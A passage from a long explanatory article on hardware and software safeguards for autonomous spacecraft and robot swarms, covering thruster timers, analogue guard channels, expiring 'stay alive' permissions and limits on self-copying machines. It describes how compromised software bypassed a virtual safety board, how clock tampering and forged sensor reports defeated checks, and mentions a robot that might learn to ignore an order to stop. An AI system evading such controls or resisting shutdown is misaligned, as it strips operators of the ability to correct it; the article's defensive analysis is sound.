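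The unit was a computer running a program, so it was more like a runtime assurance switch than a fixed circuit. But its program had only 15,000 lines, compared with about a million across the whole ship. "The smaller it is, the better you can test it," said Klaus Ludwig, ESA's software manager for ATV. Engineers analysed the numerical calculations line by line and tested the program on a computer like the one that would fly. A second company tested it independently, and some tests were meant only to break it. Development still took from 2001 to March 2006.

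On 14 March 2008 the first ATV tested its escape manoeuvre in orbit, well away from the station. ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008) reports that the unit took over from the normal controls and fired the thrusters for 200 seconds, and that controllers then went through a lengthy recovery. About 60 controllers followed the test, because a problem in survival mode would have made the ship very difficult to recover. The test is good evidence that the escape system worked in space, but controllers had planned it, so it did not show whether the unit would detect a real fault.

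ATV also had only one object to avoid, whereas a craft in a swarm of nine may move closer to one neighbour as it backs away from another. A small satellite also has little room for a second set of thrusters.

### Rockets that end their own flights

A rocket that leaves its planned path can endanger people on the ground. Traditionally, a human operator tracks the flight and can send a command to destroy the rocket. Autonomous flight termination moves that decision to a self-contained unit on board, which checks the rocket's position and motion against rules that engineers load before launch.

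NASA tested an early version on a small rocket on 5 April 2006. The system had two satellite-navigation receivers and two processors. Engineers programmed the processors independently and gave them different rules. Separate programs are less likely than identical ones to contain the same mistake. On 19 February 2017 a Falcon 9 became the first rocket to rely on such a system for a US space launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which quotes the head of the Air Force's space command.

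Autonomous flight termination is the closest flown example of a machine that stops itself to protect other people. A swarm could not copy the rocket's self-destruction, because destroying one member would scatter debris among the rest. The equivalent would be to shut that member's propellant valves permanently. Even on rockets, a false alarm can be as bad as a missed one. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that launches with people on board need extra requirements to protect the crew. A swarm may also have to use the same rules for years, whereas engineers can prepare new ones for every rocket launch.

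### A safety board for every vehicle

*Guarded Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes a barrier of this kind for each member of a swarm of drones and ground vehicles, for use where an enemy may jam radio links or break into the software. The barrier consists of guard channels made of analogue circuits, which respond directly to voltages and run no program. A typical part is a comparator, whose output changes when one voltage rises above another. If a fixed voltage represents the highest permitted thrust, no message can raise that limit.

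The channels sit between the flight controller and the motors. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms*, list six:

- A thrust clamp limits motor power and how quickly it can rise.
- An attitude guard reduces or cuts power if the vehicle tilts or turns too far or too fast.
- A proximity guard uses infrared or ultrasonic sensors to hold the vehicle back near obstacles.
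- A power and heat guard shuts equipment down if the current or temperature is too high.
- A radio guard makes the vehicle land or stop if a steady tone disappears or a stop code arrives.
- An emergency stop cuts power through an electrically isolated latch or a manual switch.

All six work in parallel, and any one of them can block or reduce a command within microseconds. If none does, the command passes unchanged.

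In this arrangement, false interventions add up across channels. If each of the six channels wrongly intervenes once every 1,000 days on average, the vehicle has a false intervention about every 167 days. A single channel may also be the only protection against a particular danger. If only the proximity guard can detect an obstacle and that guard fails, the other five channels may let the vehicle hit it.

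### What a virtual board stopped

The 2026 design paper left testing for later. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, November 2026) reported tests on a digital twin, a detailed simulation that runs real autopilot software. In the simulation, two drones and a ground vehicle defended a stretch of coast against an intruding drone. The safety board was also virtual, a program running on the same workstation as everything else.

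In the first version, the board gave a verdict on each command, and the "worker" program that had issued the command was supposed to follow that verdict. Borghoff and colleagues then added a separate gate between the worker and the autopilot. The gate passed on only the commands the board had approved. They attacked both versions, running each combination ten times.

| Attack | Veto applied by the worker | Veto applied by the gate |
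|---|---|---|
| False mission sends a drone towards a building | No collisions | No collisions |
| Compromised worker flies a drone at a building | 10 collisions | No collisions |

Without the gate, the compromised worker ignored the board and sent about 18 unsafe commands per run to the autopilot, and the drone hit the building at 4.94 metres per second every time. With the gate, none of the unsafe commands got through and the drone stopped about 5.9 metres short of the building. The board and its limits were the same in both cases, so the difference came from where the veto acted. Ten runs are too few to show how reliable the gate is, because even with no failures in ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as 28 percent.

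The board was also vulnerable to tampering with its clock. When the researchers held the clock at zero, the board could not calculate the age of its sensor readings and vetoed every command, so a healthy vehicle never moved. When they froze it at a plausible time, the board kept accepting old readings from sensors that had stopped reporting, although it still reacted to a new reading that showed an obstacle too close. Borghoff and colleagues recommend a free-running timer on the board itself, much as Ganssle recommends a separate clock for a watchdog. Their analogue channels would not need a clock to judge the age of data, but a circuit that limits how long a thruster fires does need to measure time.

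The failure most relevant to swarms occurred when an early version of the coordination software sent both drones after the same intruder and they collided, even though the safety board was running. Each drone measured distance with a single forward-pointing laser beam, but they approached each other from above, below and the side. The attitude guard reacted only after the impact, when it could not help because it worked by freezing the drone's target position, which cannot right an overturned drone.

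The twin did not model the heat guard, the radio tone, the emergency stop or the thrust clamp, which is the channel most similar to a limit on a spacecraft's thruster. The group that proposed the design also ran the tests. The tests are useful evidence about where a veto should act, but they cannot show that a board would survive an attack on the whole computer, because the board ran on that computer.

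### Coordination rules in a programmable chip

Two vehicles may need to agree on which of them moves first, and a guard on one vehicle does not check that they have. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, July 2026) proposes putting some of the rules for such agreements in a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The paper describes a concept and has no complete prototype or measurements.

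Software would still interpret sensor data and suggest actions. It would send the chip short records containing a topic, a sender, a confidence value, a timestamp and an expiry time. The chip would release a joint action only if the right records arrived close enough together, had not expired and included any approval the rules required. In a spacecraft swarm, for example, it could block a joint burn unless three members had agreed within the last ten seconds.

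Such a chip could stop a burn based on old or missing agreement, but it could not check whether the contents of each record were true. In the November tests, forged radar, radio and camera reports produced a confirmed threat in all ten runs, and only a simulated human supervisor's refusal prevented a mission. A hardware version of the same rules would accept the same forgeries.

Borghoff and colleagues also leave open the problem of how to reconfigure the chip. A swarm's rules may have to change when a member fails or joins, but if the main computer can reprogram the chip, an attacker who controls that computer can too. The design also doesn't notify neighbours of a veto, so when a guard stops one vehicle, the others carry on with their tasks. In a close formation, they could move into a place that the stopped craft has not left.

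### What has to change for spacecraft

These designs rely on vehicles that can stop. In the November tests, a drone flying at 5 metres per second needed about 4 metres to stop after a veto. At the same speed, a 10-kilogram spacecraft with a 0.1-newton thruster would have to fire it continuously for more than eight minutes and would travel 1,250 metres before stopping. A guard that only cuts thrust can prevent or shorten a bad burn, but cannot reverse the change in velocity that the burn has already caused.

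A proximity guard in space has to account for closing speed as well as distance. It also needs different sensors, since ultrasound does not travel through a vacuum, and they must cover every direction from which a neighbour could approach. Radar or laser sensors can do this, but they add mass and use power.

The tilt limit has no direct equivalent, because a spacecraft may need to point in any direction. A cap on spin rate would be more useful, and might have limited Clementine's spin. The power guard has to leave the heaters and the radio receiver on. Nobody can press an emergency switch, so a radio command that bypasses the main computer has to replace it.

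Radiation can upset simple circuits as well as computers. A charged particle may make a comparator's output flicker for some microseconds and cause a false veto. A filter that ignores signals shorter than 10 milliseconds, called a persistence filter, would prevent such vetoes. This delay would let the thruster in the example add only a tenth of a millimetre per second to the craft's speed.

### How much damage can one thruster do?

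The simplest safeguard for a spacecraft is a timer on the thruster valve. Many thruster valves stay open only while current flows, and a spring closes them when it stops. A small circuit can cut that current after a fixed time, whatever the computer commands.

With a 30-second timer, one firing of a 0.1-newton thruster can change the speed of a 10-kilogram craft by at most 0.3 metres per second. Designers should calculate this limit for the craft at its lightest, because the same thrust changes its speed more when the tank is nearly empty. They should also count all the thrusters together, since two firing in the same direction double the change.

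The timer alone is easy to defeat. A faulty program can fire for 29 seconds, pause for a moment and fire again, and in an hour it can build up nearly 36 metres per second. The circuit therefore needs a budget that carries over from one firing to the next. Suppose it stores 30 seconds of firing time, subtracts every second that the valve is open and adds back one second each half-hour, up to 30. The most that any program can then do is

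largest delta-v = (F/m) × (B + rT)

where F is the thrust, m the mass, B the stored firing time, r the rate at which the budget refills and T the time that has passed. In this example the limit is 0.78 metres per second in the first day and 3.66 in the first week.

Tank size sets a final limit. If the craft carries 100 grams of gas that leaves the thruster at 600 metres per second, the rocket equation gives

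total delta-v = 600 × ln(10 / 9.9) ≈ 6 metres per second

No command can change a spacecraft's velocity by more than its propellant allows. A craft in a circular orbit 1,000 kilometres above Mars would need roughly 180 metres per second to dip into the atmosphere, so one with too little propellant for that could not reach the surface by firing its thruster, even if its software malfunctioned. The small tank would also rule out many useful manoeuvres, and nobody could refill it.

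Without the budget circuit, a runaway program could use up all the gas in ten minutes. With it, the program would need about 12 days, which gives people on Earth time to respond even if the spacecraft is at Neptune. The gas would still run out before the end of a solar conjunction as long as the most recent one at Mars, which lasted 18 days. A budget that refilled by 15 seconds a day would leave half the gas after 18 days.

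Spacecraft flying close together need a much tighter limit. In the earlier example of two satellites above Earth, a burn of 8 centimetres per second at the wrong moment removed the height difference that kept them apart. This thruster can deliver that in eight seconds. A limit of four seconds a day would preserve half the gap on the first day, but a second day's burn could remove the rest. The limit would also slow ordinary work. The simulated transfer of the VISORS satellites needed a velocity change of 0.27 metres per second, which would take the example craft nearly a week.

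A timer cannot close a valve that has jammed open, so the craft also needs a second valve nearer the tank and a sensor that detects whether the thruster is firing. NASA's propulsion standard requires direct measurement wherever a reading helps to control a catastrophic hazard. A sensor on the valve is better than one on the mechanism that moves it, because the link between them can break, as happened on a Space Shuttle valve. The standard also calls for at least three readings during the shortest firing, so that even a firing that brief is detected. If it lasts 20 milliseconds, the sensor has to take about 150 readings a second.

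### The case for limits that nobody can change

No program can rewrite a limit made of wires and fixed components. An attacker who had stolen every signing key could replace all the flight software and still get no more than 30 seconds of thrust from a full budget. A tired operations team could not loosen the limit by mistake either, the way operators loosened the safeguards on NASA's 70-metre antenna in California. Software filters can make finer judgements about each command, but they do not protect against an attacker who can update them. RoboRebound's actuator node comes closer to the protection of a wired limit because the main computer cannot reprogram it.

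Engineers can also test a small circuit in every possible state, which is impossible for flight software. If the circuit's inputs and internal memory amount to 20 bits, it has about a million possible states, and a test machine that tries 1,000 a second can check them all in less than 18 minutes. With 64 bits, a machine that tried a billion states a second would need almost 600 years. ATV's unit was far too complex for such a check, although it was small by the standards of spacecraft software. The circuit for the cumulative budget has to be simple enough to test this way, which is a good reason to count firing time in whole seconds and leave out anything inessential.

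The test results also stay valid for as long as the parts do, whereas every software update calls for new tests.

### What a fixed circuit does not know

A circuit that compares measurements with thresholds has no information about why the craft is firing its thrusters, and a 20-second burn can cause a collision or prevent one. A threshold is useful only if harmful burns are usually larger than necessary ones. That is often true of burns that waste propellant, since there is no good reason for a program to empty the tank. Near another craft, harmful and necessary burns may be the same size, so a timer cannot distinguish them. The craft then needs other protection, such as orbits that reduce the risk of collision or a check on the direction of thrust.

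A veto can therefore cause the accident it is supposed to prevent. Suppose another craft will arrive in 60 seconds, and the example craft must fire for 20 seconds and then drift to move 10 metres aside. It can do this with a full budget, but if earlier burns have left only five seconds of firing time, it will move less than 3 metres. NASA's propulsion standard warns that the wrong protective action can be as dangerous as the original failure.

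Designers can keep part of the burn-time budget in reserve. Ordinary burns would stop when 20 seconds remained, and the circuit would release the rest only if a separate proximity sensor detected something close. An attacker could unlock the reserve by steering the craft towards a neighbour, but still couldn't exceed the total budget. The reserve has to be large enough for a real escape, which also makes it large enough for a harmful burn. The limit makes a swarm safer overall only if it stops harmful burns more often than it cuts escapes short, and nobody has flown enough close swarms to know whether it does.

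### Old parts and wrong numbers

Even a fixed circuit will change over time. Valves wear, electronic parts drift with age and temperature, and a timer that once stopped at 30 seconds may later stop at 33 or not at all. NASA requires teams to track valve cycles, thruster pulses and total firing time because some parts have failed early after ground tests used up more of their life than designers expected.

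Regular tests in flight can reveal a limit that has stopped working, a failure that nobody noticed in time on the California antenna. The craft could close the valve nearer the tank, command a 35-second firing and check that the current stops after 30 seconds. Almost no propellant would escape. Each test wears the valves a little, so testing once every few months may be enough.

Spare timers can keep one failure from disabling the thruster. With three timers, the circuit could follow any two that agree, although timers from the same faulty batch may still fail together.

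A wrong limit is harder to deal with. The virtual safety board's default proximity limit of 1.5 metres would have allowed crashes, because a drone at cruising speed needed about 4 metres to stop. Its default tilt limit of 30 degrees would have interrupted ordinary flight, because the autopilot tilts a drone by up to 45 degrees in normal acceleration. Borghoff and colleagues corrected both limits by changing the settings. If the same limits had been fixed in circuits on a spacecraft at Mars, the mission could not have changed them.

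The strongest reply is to fix very few limits in hardware and make them generous. The circuit in the example could allow 30 seconds of firing, enough for most plans to change without reaching the limit. Operators could set a tighter limit in software and correct it as they learned more. This would keep the craft repairable, but an attacker could remove the software limit, so the hardware limit would still have to be strict enough to protect anything the mission has no right to risk.

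The circuit could also let operators tighten a limit but never loosen it, for example by burning out one of several tiny fuses. They could then correct a limit that proved too loose. An attacker could also burn the fuses and leave the craft permanently unable to maneuver, so the circuit would need a minimum allowance that no command could remove, perhaps the 20 seconds needed for an escape.

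## Should a machine stop unless it is told to continue?

A fixed limit on a thruster restrains a rogue spacecraft but leaves it running. Engineers could instead build a machine that shuts down unless it keeps receiving permission to continue, which researchers call death by default. This design has been proposed, but no spacecraft has flown with it.

### A swarm that needs permission to stay alive

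The idea that a machine should stop unless told to continue comes from apoptosis, a process in which many cells in the body destroy themselves unless they keep receiving chemical signals. In *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, Sterritt and Hinchey suggested copying this in ANTS, a NASA concept for a thousand tiny spacecraft in the asteroid belt.

A factory ship would assemble the ANTS craft in space and release them. NASA planned to divide them into ten specialist classes. Most would be workers, each carrying one kind of instrument, such as a magnetometer. Rulers would choose asteroids and direct the workers, while messengers relayed data. Sterritt and Hinchey expected a launch between 2020 and 2030, but ANTS is still a concept. In *Inspiration for Space 2.0 from Autonomous NanoTechnology Swarms Concept missions*, Sterritt, Wilkie and colleagues ask whether CubeSats could eventually carry it out.

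Each ruler would send its workers a regular "stay alive" signal. If a worker malfunctioned and could not repair itself, or disrupted the others, the ruler would stop sending the signal and the worker would shut down. The same would happen to workers with collision damage or worn-out batteries. Another worker could take over the job, or people on Earth could send a replacement. A swarm of a thousand can tolerate some mistaken shutdowns, but a swarm of nine would lose a ninth of its members with each one.

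Deciding when to stop the signal is difficult. In a test, NASA's Deep Space 1 probe replaced much of its routine data with a simple health report, a radio tone that showed how urgently the probe needed attention. Sterritt and Hinchey, in *Engineering Ultimate Self-Protection in Autonomic Agents for Space Exploration Missions*, report that operators then lost their feel for how the probe normally behaved, so engineers added summaries of its measurements. A ruler that received only a short health report from each worker would have just as little information for deciding when to stop the signal.

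### Silence or an order

Sterritt distinguishes two forms of programmed death. In the strong form, a machine shuts down when the "stay alive" signal stops. In the weak form, it shuts down when it receives an explicit order. He accepts that not every machine needs the strong form, but prefers it where safety matters because an order to stop may never arrive, and a robot that adapts could learn to ignore one.

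The first reason applies well to distant spacecraft. A craft whose antenna has turned away from Earth, as Mars Global Surveyor's did, cannot receive an order, but a timer on board can still run out. The second reason holds only if the robot cannot change the timer, so the timer, like a watchdog, needs its own circuit, which would cut power to the thrusters when the time runs out.

The permission also has to expire on a fixed date. Sterritt and Hinchey describe a university that retired a computer and reused its name for a new machine a few years later. The new machine began receiving emails up to three years old that had been waiting on relay computers. In a swarm, a messenger could likewise deliver an old "stay alive" signal after the ruler had decided to withdraw it. A signed permission that names one craft and one expiry date would prevent this, as long as nobody can set back the craft's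 clock.

Under the strong form, an attacker could shut down healthy craft by jamming the signal, without having to break into them. Sterritt replies that jamming could also block an order to stop and leave a dangerous craft running, so both forms need communications that resist jamming.

If each craft needs permission to continue (the strong form), jamming can disable the whole swarm. If craft stop only when ordered to (the weak form), jamming does harm only when one has already gone wrong. Suppose each craft has a 5 percent chance per year of losing contact for so long that the strong form wrongly shuts it down, and a 1 percent chance of going rogue. If an order to stop works on half of the rogue craft, the weak form leaves a 0.5 percent chance per year of a rogue that nobody can stop. The strong form is then worthwhile only if such a rogue does more than ten times as much harm as the loss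 of a healthy craft. That could be true near Europa or in a tight formation, but it is unlikely for a few craft far from each other and from anything else.

The ANTS proposal also assumes that mission control and the swarm form a trusted private environment. It mainly defends against faulty workers. An attacker who took over a ruler could shut down its healthy workers and keep compromised ones running.

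### How long should permission last?

If permission to continue comes from Earth, it has to outlast the longest period that a healthy craft may go without commands. During the 2023 solar conjunction, JPL sent no commands to Mars for 14 days. With one contact a day, permission would have to last about 15 days to cover that pause. The most recent pause lasted 18 days and would have required about 19.

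If an attacker took over a craft just after its last renewal, the craft could also keep acting for 15 days, because people on Earth would have to wait for the permission to run out even if they noticed at once. That is about 650 times as long as the 33 minutes it took two craft 100 metres apart to collide in the earlier example at Mars.

Permissions can vary in length. Controllers could send three-day permissions for most of the two years between conjunctions, and a 15-day permission just before the Sun disrupts communication. An attacker who knew the schedule would wait for the 15-day permission, so it should allow less. For example, it could let the spacecraft run its receiver, heaters and pointing system but not its thrusters.

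Controllers can plan for the loss of contact during conjunction, but some losses are unexpected. ESA lost contact with the Coronagraph, one of the two Proba-3 spacecraft, for 32 days before recovering it, and it later returned to work undamaged. A timer that permanently shut the spacecraft down after 15 days of silence, and kept counting without power, would have made that recovery impossible. A longer limit would protect healthy craft from such accidents, but it would give a rogue craft the same extra time to operate.

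Permission from nearby craft can expire much sooner, because their signals arrive in a fraction of a second. If an ANTS ruler renewed permission every few seconds, each permission could last a minute. A craft drifting at 5 centimetres per second moves 3 metres in that time.

The workers would then depend on their ruler. Suppose the thousand craft fly in 100 teams of ten, each with one ruler, and 65 percent of all craft are destroyed at random, in line with the planners' estimate. Of the 350 survivors, 35 are rulers, about 110 are other craft that still have a ruler, and the remaining 205 are healthy but receive no signal. Sterritt and Hinchey would promote workers to replace lost rulers, but this would have to happen before the permissions run out, which is within a minute if each permission lasts one minute.

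RoboRebound's tokens, which several neighbours issue after checking a robot's log, avoid dependence on a single ruler.

| Source of permission | How long a rogue craft could act | Who could keep it running | What could stop a healthy craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | About 15 days around a two-week conjunction | Someone who has stolen the signing keys | An unexpectedly long silence |
| One ruler nearby | About a minute | A compromised ruler | Loss of the ruler |
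| Several neighbours | Seconds to minutes | Enough compromised neighbours | Too few working neighbours |

Many spacecraft already carry a command-loss timer, which also measures silence from Earth. When it runs out, the craft starts searching for a way to restore contact instead of shutting down. A craft with both timers should have enough time to search before its permission ends. If the command-loss timer runs out after five days and the permission after 15, the craft has ten days to search, enough for more than 30 attempts at seven hours each. Before a conjunction, controllers would have to lengthen the command-loss timer so that the craft did not start swapping healthy radios.

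### What shutdown should mean in orbit

A robot on the ground can usually stop where it is, but a spacecraft that shuts down stays in orbit as an obstacle. *Method of improving system performance and survivability through changing function* (Hinchey and Vassev, 2012), a NASA patent, lists several ways a failing craft could sacrifice itself. It could switch itself off, explode, or steer into an asteroid, a planet or the Sun. It could also give up its job and shield its replacement.

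Hinchey and Vassev suggest the explosion for a craft that is too damaged to move and might be in the way of others. But an explosion replaces one object on a predictable path with many fragments that the swarm may be unable to track. Each fragment's orbit also leads back through the site of the explosion, at least until other forces change it. Every healthy member would also have to carry an explosive charge that a false alarm or an attacker could set off.

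TechCentral.ie's *Lero collaboration with NASA highlighted by New Scientist* describes software that would steer a failing craft away from the others. The craft would need working thrusters and navigation to do this, and those may be the parts that have failed, as DART's navigation did. The shield has a similar weakness, since it requires a faulty craft to fly close to a healthy one. A failing craft that steered away from the swarm and into Mars or Europa would also risk contaminating a place that the mission has to protect.

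TIME reported a gentler version, in which the failing craft drains its batteries and vents its remaining fuel so that it will not explode in a collision. The other craft then steer around it. But escaping gas pushes a spacecraft. In the thruster example, venting the full tank in one direction would change the craft's speed by about 6 metres per second. Two opposite vents would nearly cancel out, but if one pushed 2 percent harder than the other, the craft would still gain about 6 centimetres per second. That is close to the 8 centimetres per second that removed the height difference between two satellites in an earlier example.

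Neighbours also have to know where the dead craft is. *After a month of no answer* reports that after MAVEN fell silent at Mars, NASA's Curiosity rover twice tried to photograph it passing overhead and did not find it. Stahl (2026), in *NASA has lost a spacecraft around Mars. Is MAVEN gone for good?*, writes that NASA had never accidentally lost track of a spacecraft orbiting another planet. Even Mars Global Surveyor stayed in its planned orbit after it failed. CBS News' *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter* (2026) reports that MAVEN was turning 2.7 times a minute. A craft that shuts down should keep a simple radio beacon running, and because it may be spinning, the beacon's antennas should work whichever way the craft is facing.

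*Achieving Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Autonomic and Apoptotic Computing* (Sterritt, 2020) argues that self-destruction suits components better than whole systems. For most spacecraft, the thruster is the right component to disable. The receiver, heaters, solar panels and beacon can stay on, so neighbours can track the craft and engineers can still repair it. Near Earth, designers also have to get dead satellites out of orbit. Sterritt describes research on building a programmed end into CubeSats so they do not add to space debris.

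In *Biologically-Inspired Concepts for Autonomic Self-Protection in Multiagent Systems*, Sterritt and Hinchey propose a reversible alternative called quiescence, or self-sleep. A suspect craft would sleep until the situation became clearer, then resume work or shut down for good. Worker craft could also sleep through a solar storm. Under the same proposal, a program would pause before a risky action until it received confirmation. On a spacecraft, this could mean keeping the thrusters locked until permission arrived for each burn. During a long silence, the mission would then lose some manoeuvres but not the craft, although a locked craft could not dodge a neighbour.

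### Machines that build copies of themselves

Stopping one machine is not enough if it has already built others with the same defect. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is developing parts of a machine that would copy itself on the Moon using local materials. When he described the project in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), his group had 3D-printed electric motors but not the active electronics needed for a computer. The safeguards he proposes are for a machine that does not yet exist.

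Such machines could multiply quickly. If every machine copies itself once per generation, the population doubles each time, so one machine becomes 1,024 after ten generations and more than a million after 20.

Ellery's main safeguard is a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes. In most human cells, telomeres get shorter each time the cell divides, and after roughly 50 divisions the cell stops dividing. Ellery would store the machine's building instructions in magnetic core memory, an old, radiation-resistant type made of small magnetic rings. A tail of blank memory cells, one for each generation allowed, would lead into it.

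Before building a copy, the machine would physically remove one cell from its own tail. It would then build the copy a blank memory with an equally short tail and write the instructions into it. When no cells are left, neither machine can make another copy. Ellery prefers removing a real part to lowering a number in software because he considers it more robust.

The table shows what happens if the limit is ten generations, one of the 1,024 machines has a counter that never runs out, and every copy of that machine inherits the fault.

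| Generations after the limit | All counters work | One counter has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,055 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,047 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,049,599 |

The danger depends on whether the copies inherit the fault. If the copies' counters work and have already run out, only the faulty machine keeps copying itself, adding one machine per generation, or 20 after 20 generations.

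Larger populations need more reliable counters. If each new machine has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that its copies inherit, a population of 1,024 has about a 0.1 percent chance of a runaway, and a population of 1.6 million has about an 80 percent chance. Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* suggests protecting functions such as the counter with several copies and a majority vote. With three independent counters, the larger population's chance of a runaway falls to about 1 in 200,000. A design error shared by the counters would remove most of that benefit.

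### How a counter can fail like a cancer

Ellery would like each machine to build two copies per generation, because the population would then triple each time. It would reach about 1.6 million in 13 generations, whereas machines that build one copy each would need about 21 to pass that number.

But the faster design removes one cell from the machine's tail and then builds two copies, so it needs a second counter to track the copies made since the last removal. If this counter sticks, the machine can go on building copies without shortening its tail again. Ellery compares this to cancer. In 85 to 90 percent of human tumours, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres is active, so the cells can keep dividing.

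Ellery reached this conclusion by analysing the design, without simulating it or testing hardware, but the reasoning is sound. It supports building one copy per generation unless the mission urgently needs the extra speed.

As a last defence, Ellery proposes a computer virus stored in every machine. If a machine began a third copy of itself in one generation, the virus would overwrite the settings of the machine's neural networks so that they could do little except output those settings. He rejected setting every connection to zero because thin metal whiskers can grow across gaps in a circuit and might reconnect it. The virus still needs a way to detect the third copy without relying on the counter that has just failed. A false trigger could also disable healthy machines.

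### Copying errors and missing salt

Errors in copying the instructions could weaken any of these safeguards, and natural selection would favour machines whose limits had failed. Most errors would make a machine work worse, but one that disabled the counter would spread, because machines with that error would make more copies.

Ellery and Eiben would prevent it with error-correcting codes, which add check bits to the instructions so that a machine can find and repair mistakes. A simple one, the Hamming code, adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can correct one wrong bit in each group of seven. Ellery and Eiben recommend several layers of stronger codes and about five copies of the instructions.

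They write that space systems routinely achieve an error rate of one per billion bits, but that one per million billion would be desirable. If the instructions are a million bits long, the first rate means about one copy in a thousand contains an error, or about 1,600 machines in a population of 1.6 million. At the second rate, the chance of any error in the whole population is about 1 in 600. Error correction therefore greatly slows evolution but does not stop it.

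Ellery and Eiben would also fix the settings of the machines' neural networks so that the machines could not learn. This would help with Sterritt's concern about a robot that learns to ignore an order to stop. However, the circuits would vary slightly in manufacture, so engineers would need some way to adjust them. Ellery and Eiben argue that "partial control is no control", so they doubt that people could safely allow limited learning or evolution.

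The lunar machines' strongest external safeguard is their dependence on ordinary salt. The Moon has little sodium or chlorine, so the machines would need shipments from Earth. Without salt they could not make certain motor magnets, clear glass, silicone or the material they need to extract metals. This resembles death by default, except that the machines need a shipment rather than a signal to continue. Nobody has to send an order to stop, and jamming the radio has no effect. If a runaway machine had enough salt for 1,000 copies, it and its descendants would run out in the tenth generation.

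Withholding salt prevents new copies but does not stop existing machines, which might recover salt from broken machines. Ellery and Eiben add a second supply that people could cut off: tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a central mine near the Moon's south pole. Central supplies would become bottlenecks as the number of machines grew. The salt limit would not work on Mars, and withholding either supply could not restrain a machine travelling to other stars.

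An expiring permission could provide another limit, but only if new machines do not start with a fresh one. Suppose permission lasts 15 days and building a copy takes five. If every copy starts with a new 15-day permission, it can build more copies before its own expires, and the copying can continue indefinitely. A runaway machine and all its descendants stop on the same day if each copy inherits its parent's expiry date, and by then there are at most eight of them.

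Ellery and Eiben also consider building every machine in a central factory, which people could shut down. They reject this as impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-copying. A swarm like ANTS does not need that benefit, because its factory ship could build a thousand spacecraft, none of which could build another.

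## How would these safeguards fit together in one mission?

A real mission would combine several safeguards, and some would interfere with each other, as a hypothetical mission shows. Ten identical craft survey an asteroid similar to Eros, 15 light-minutes from Earth, so a craft that sends a warning waits at least 30 minutes for a reply. The craft circle the asteroid every three days, 90 kilometres from its centre, at about 2.2 metres per second. Their orbits keep them at least 500 metres apart, and tiny burns every six days correct the drift. Each craft weighs 10 kilograms and has the same 0.1-newton thruster and small gas tank as in the earlier examples, with enough gas for about 6 metres per second of delta-v.

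### One leader, a rotating leader or no leader

Ten craft need some way to decide which one goes where. *Multiple agent-based autonomy for satellite constellations* (Schetter, Campbell and Surka, 2003) described the options for a planned US Air Force cluster of eight radar satellites flying less than 250 metres apart. One satellite can make all the decisions and send commands to the other seven. A leader can also share the planning. When the cluster rearranges itself, each follower calculates the delta-v it would need to reach each possible position, and the leader assigns positions to keep propellant use even. The cluster can also have several leaders, or none. A single leader that decides everything is the easiest to build and needs the fewest messages, but the arrangement is rigid. A cluster of equals adapts best but must communicate constantly.

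Central control tends to perform better while everything works. *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (2024) found this for robots and drones covering an area together, but it did not test a failed supervisor or disturbed radio links. Dunlap and colleagues likewise had fewer failures with one central safety filter than with separate ones. According to *Facultative Swarming* (2026), central systems break down when their communication fails, and leaderless swarms are hard to verify formally. Wang rates satellites that coordinate among themselves very high for both fault tolerance and difficulty of verification, though these ratings are judgements, not measurements.

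A rotating leader is a compromise, and NASA plans to use one on the three small rovers it is sending to the Moon. Every half-hour the rovers will shut down to cool, and when they restart they will compare their health and elect the fittest as leader, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Trio of Mini Rovers Will Team Up to Explore the Moon*. Replacing a leader can be quick. In tests of *SWARM+* (2026), a system that shares out computing jobs, assigning a job took 0.81 seconds on average whether or not the researchers had disabled a coordinator. Outages that removed a whole group at once did more harm.

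A compromised member could exploit an election by lying about its condition. In the design by Schetter and colleagues, satellites bid to fill a vacant leadership role by reporting the state of their instruments, power, thrusters and fuel, so a hijacked craft that reported perfect health would probably win. Leaderless planning can have the same problem. In *Decentralized Bi-Level Optimization for Cooperative Orbital Transportation of a Rigid Payload* (2026), each craft searches for a plan and the group adopts the one with the best score, so a craft that reported a false score could make everyone follow a bad plan.

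| Choice for the ten craft | What can fail | Who notices | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | Planning stops if it breaks, and a hijacked leader can misdirect all ten | Followers notice silence, but may not notice a bad plan | 9 links and the simplest software |
| Rotating leader | Planning pauses during an election, and a liar may win it | Followers notice silence, and the next leader may notice a bad plan | Every craft carries the leader's software |
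| No leader | Craft may act on different plans | Any neighbour that compares plans | Up to 45 links and the most testing |
| Identical craft | One defect can disable all ten | Possibly nobody, because all the copies agree | One design to build and test |
| Varied craft | Versions may misread one another's messages | Craft whose results differ | Several designs to build, test and update |

A rotating leader suits this mission for routine planning, as long as each craft can avoid a collision without the leader's approval. Voting on every decision would require a lot of communication. A group of ten can tolerate at most three craft that send false messages, and tolerating three with Lamport's method would take 3,609 messages for a single order.

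### Ten copies of one mistake

Most of the risk of losing the whole swarm would come from its shared software. If each of ten craft has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing all ten is 10⁻²⁰. A 0.1 percent chance that their common program contains a defect fatal to all of them raises that chance to at least 0.1 percent.

Running one program on five craft and a different program on the other five would only partly help. If each program has a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal defect and the defects are independent, the chance of losing all ten craft to such defects falls to one in a million. If one in ten of those defects appears in both programs, the chance is about one in 10,000. The chance of losing at least five craft nearly doubles, because either program could be defective. A second program is worth having only if half the swarm can still do something useful and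 the two programs fail independently.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

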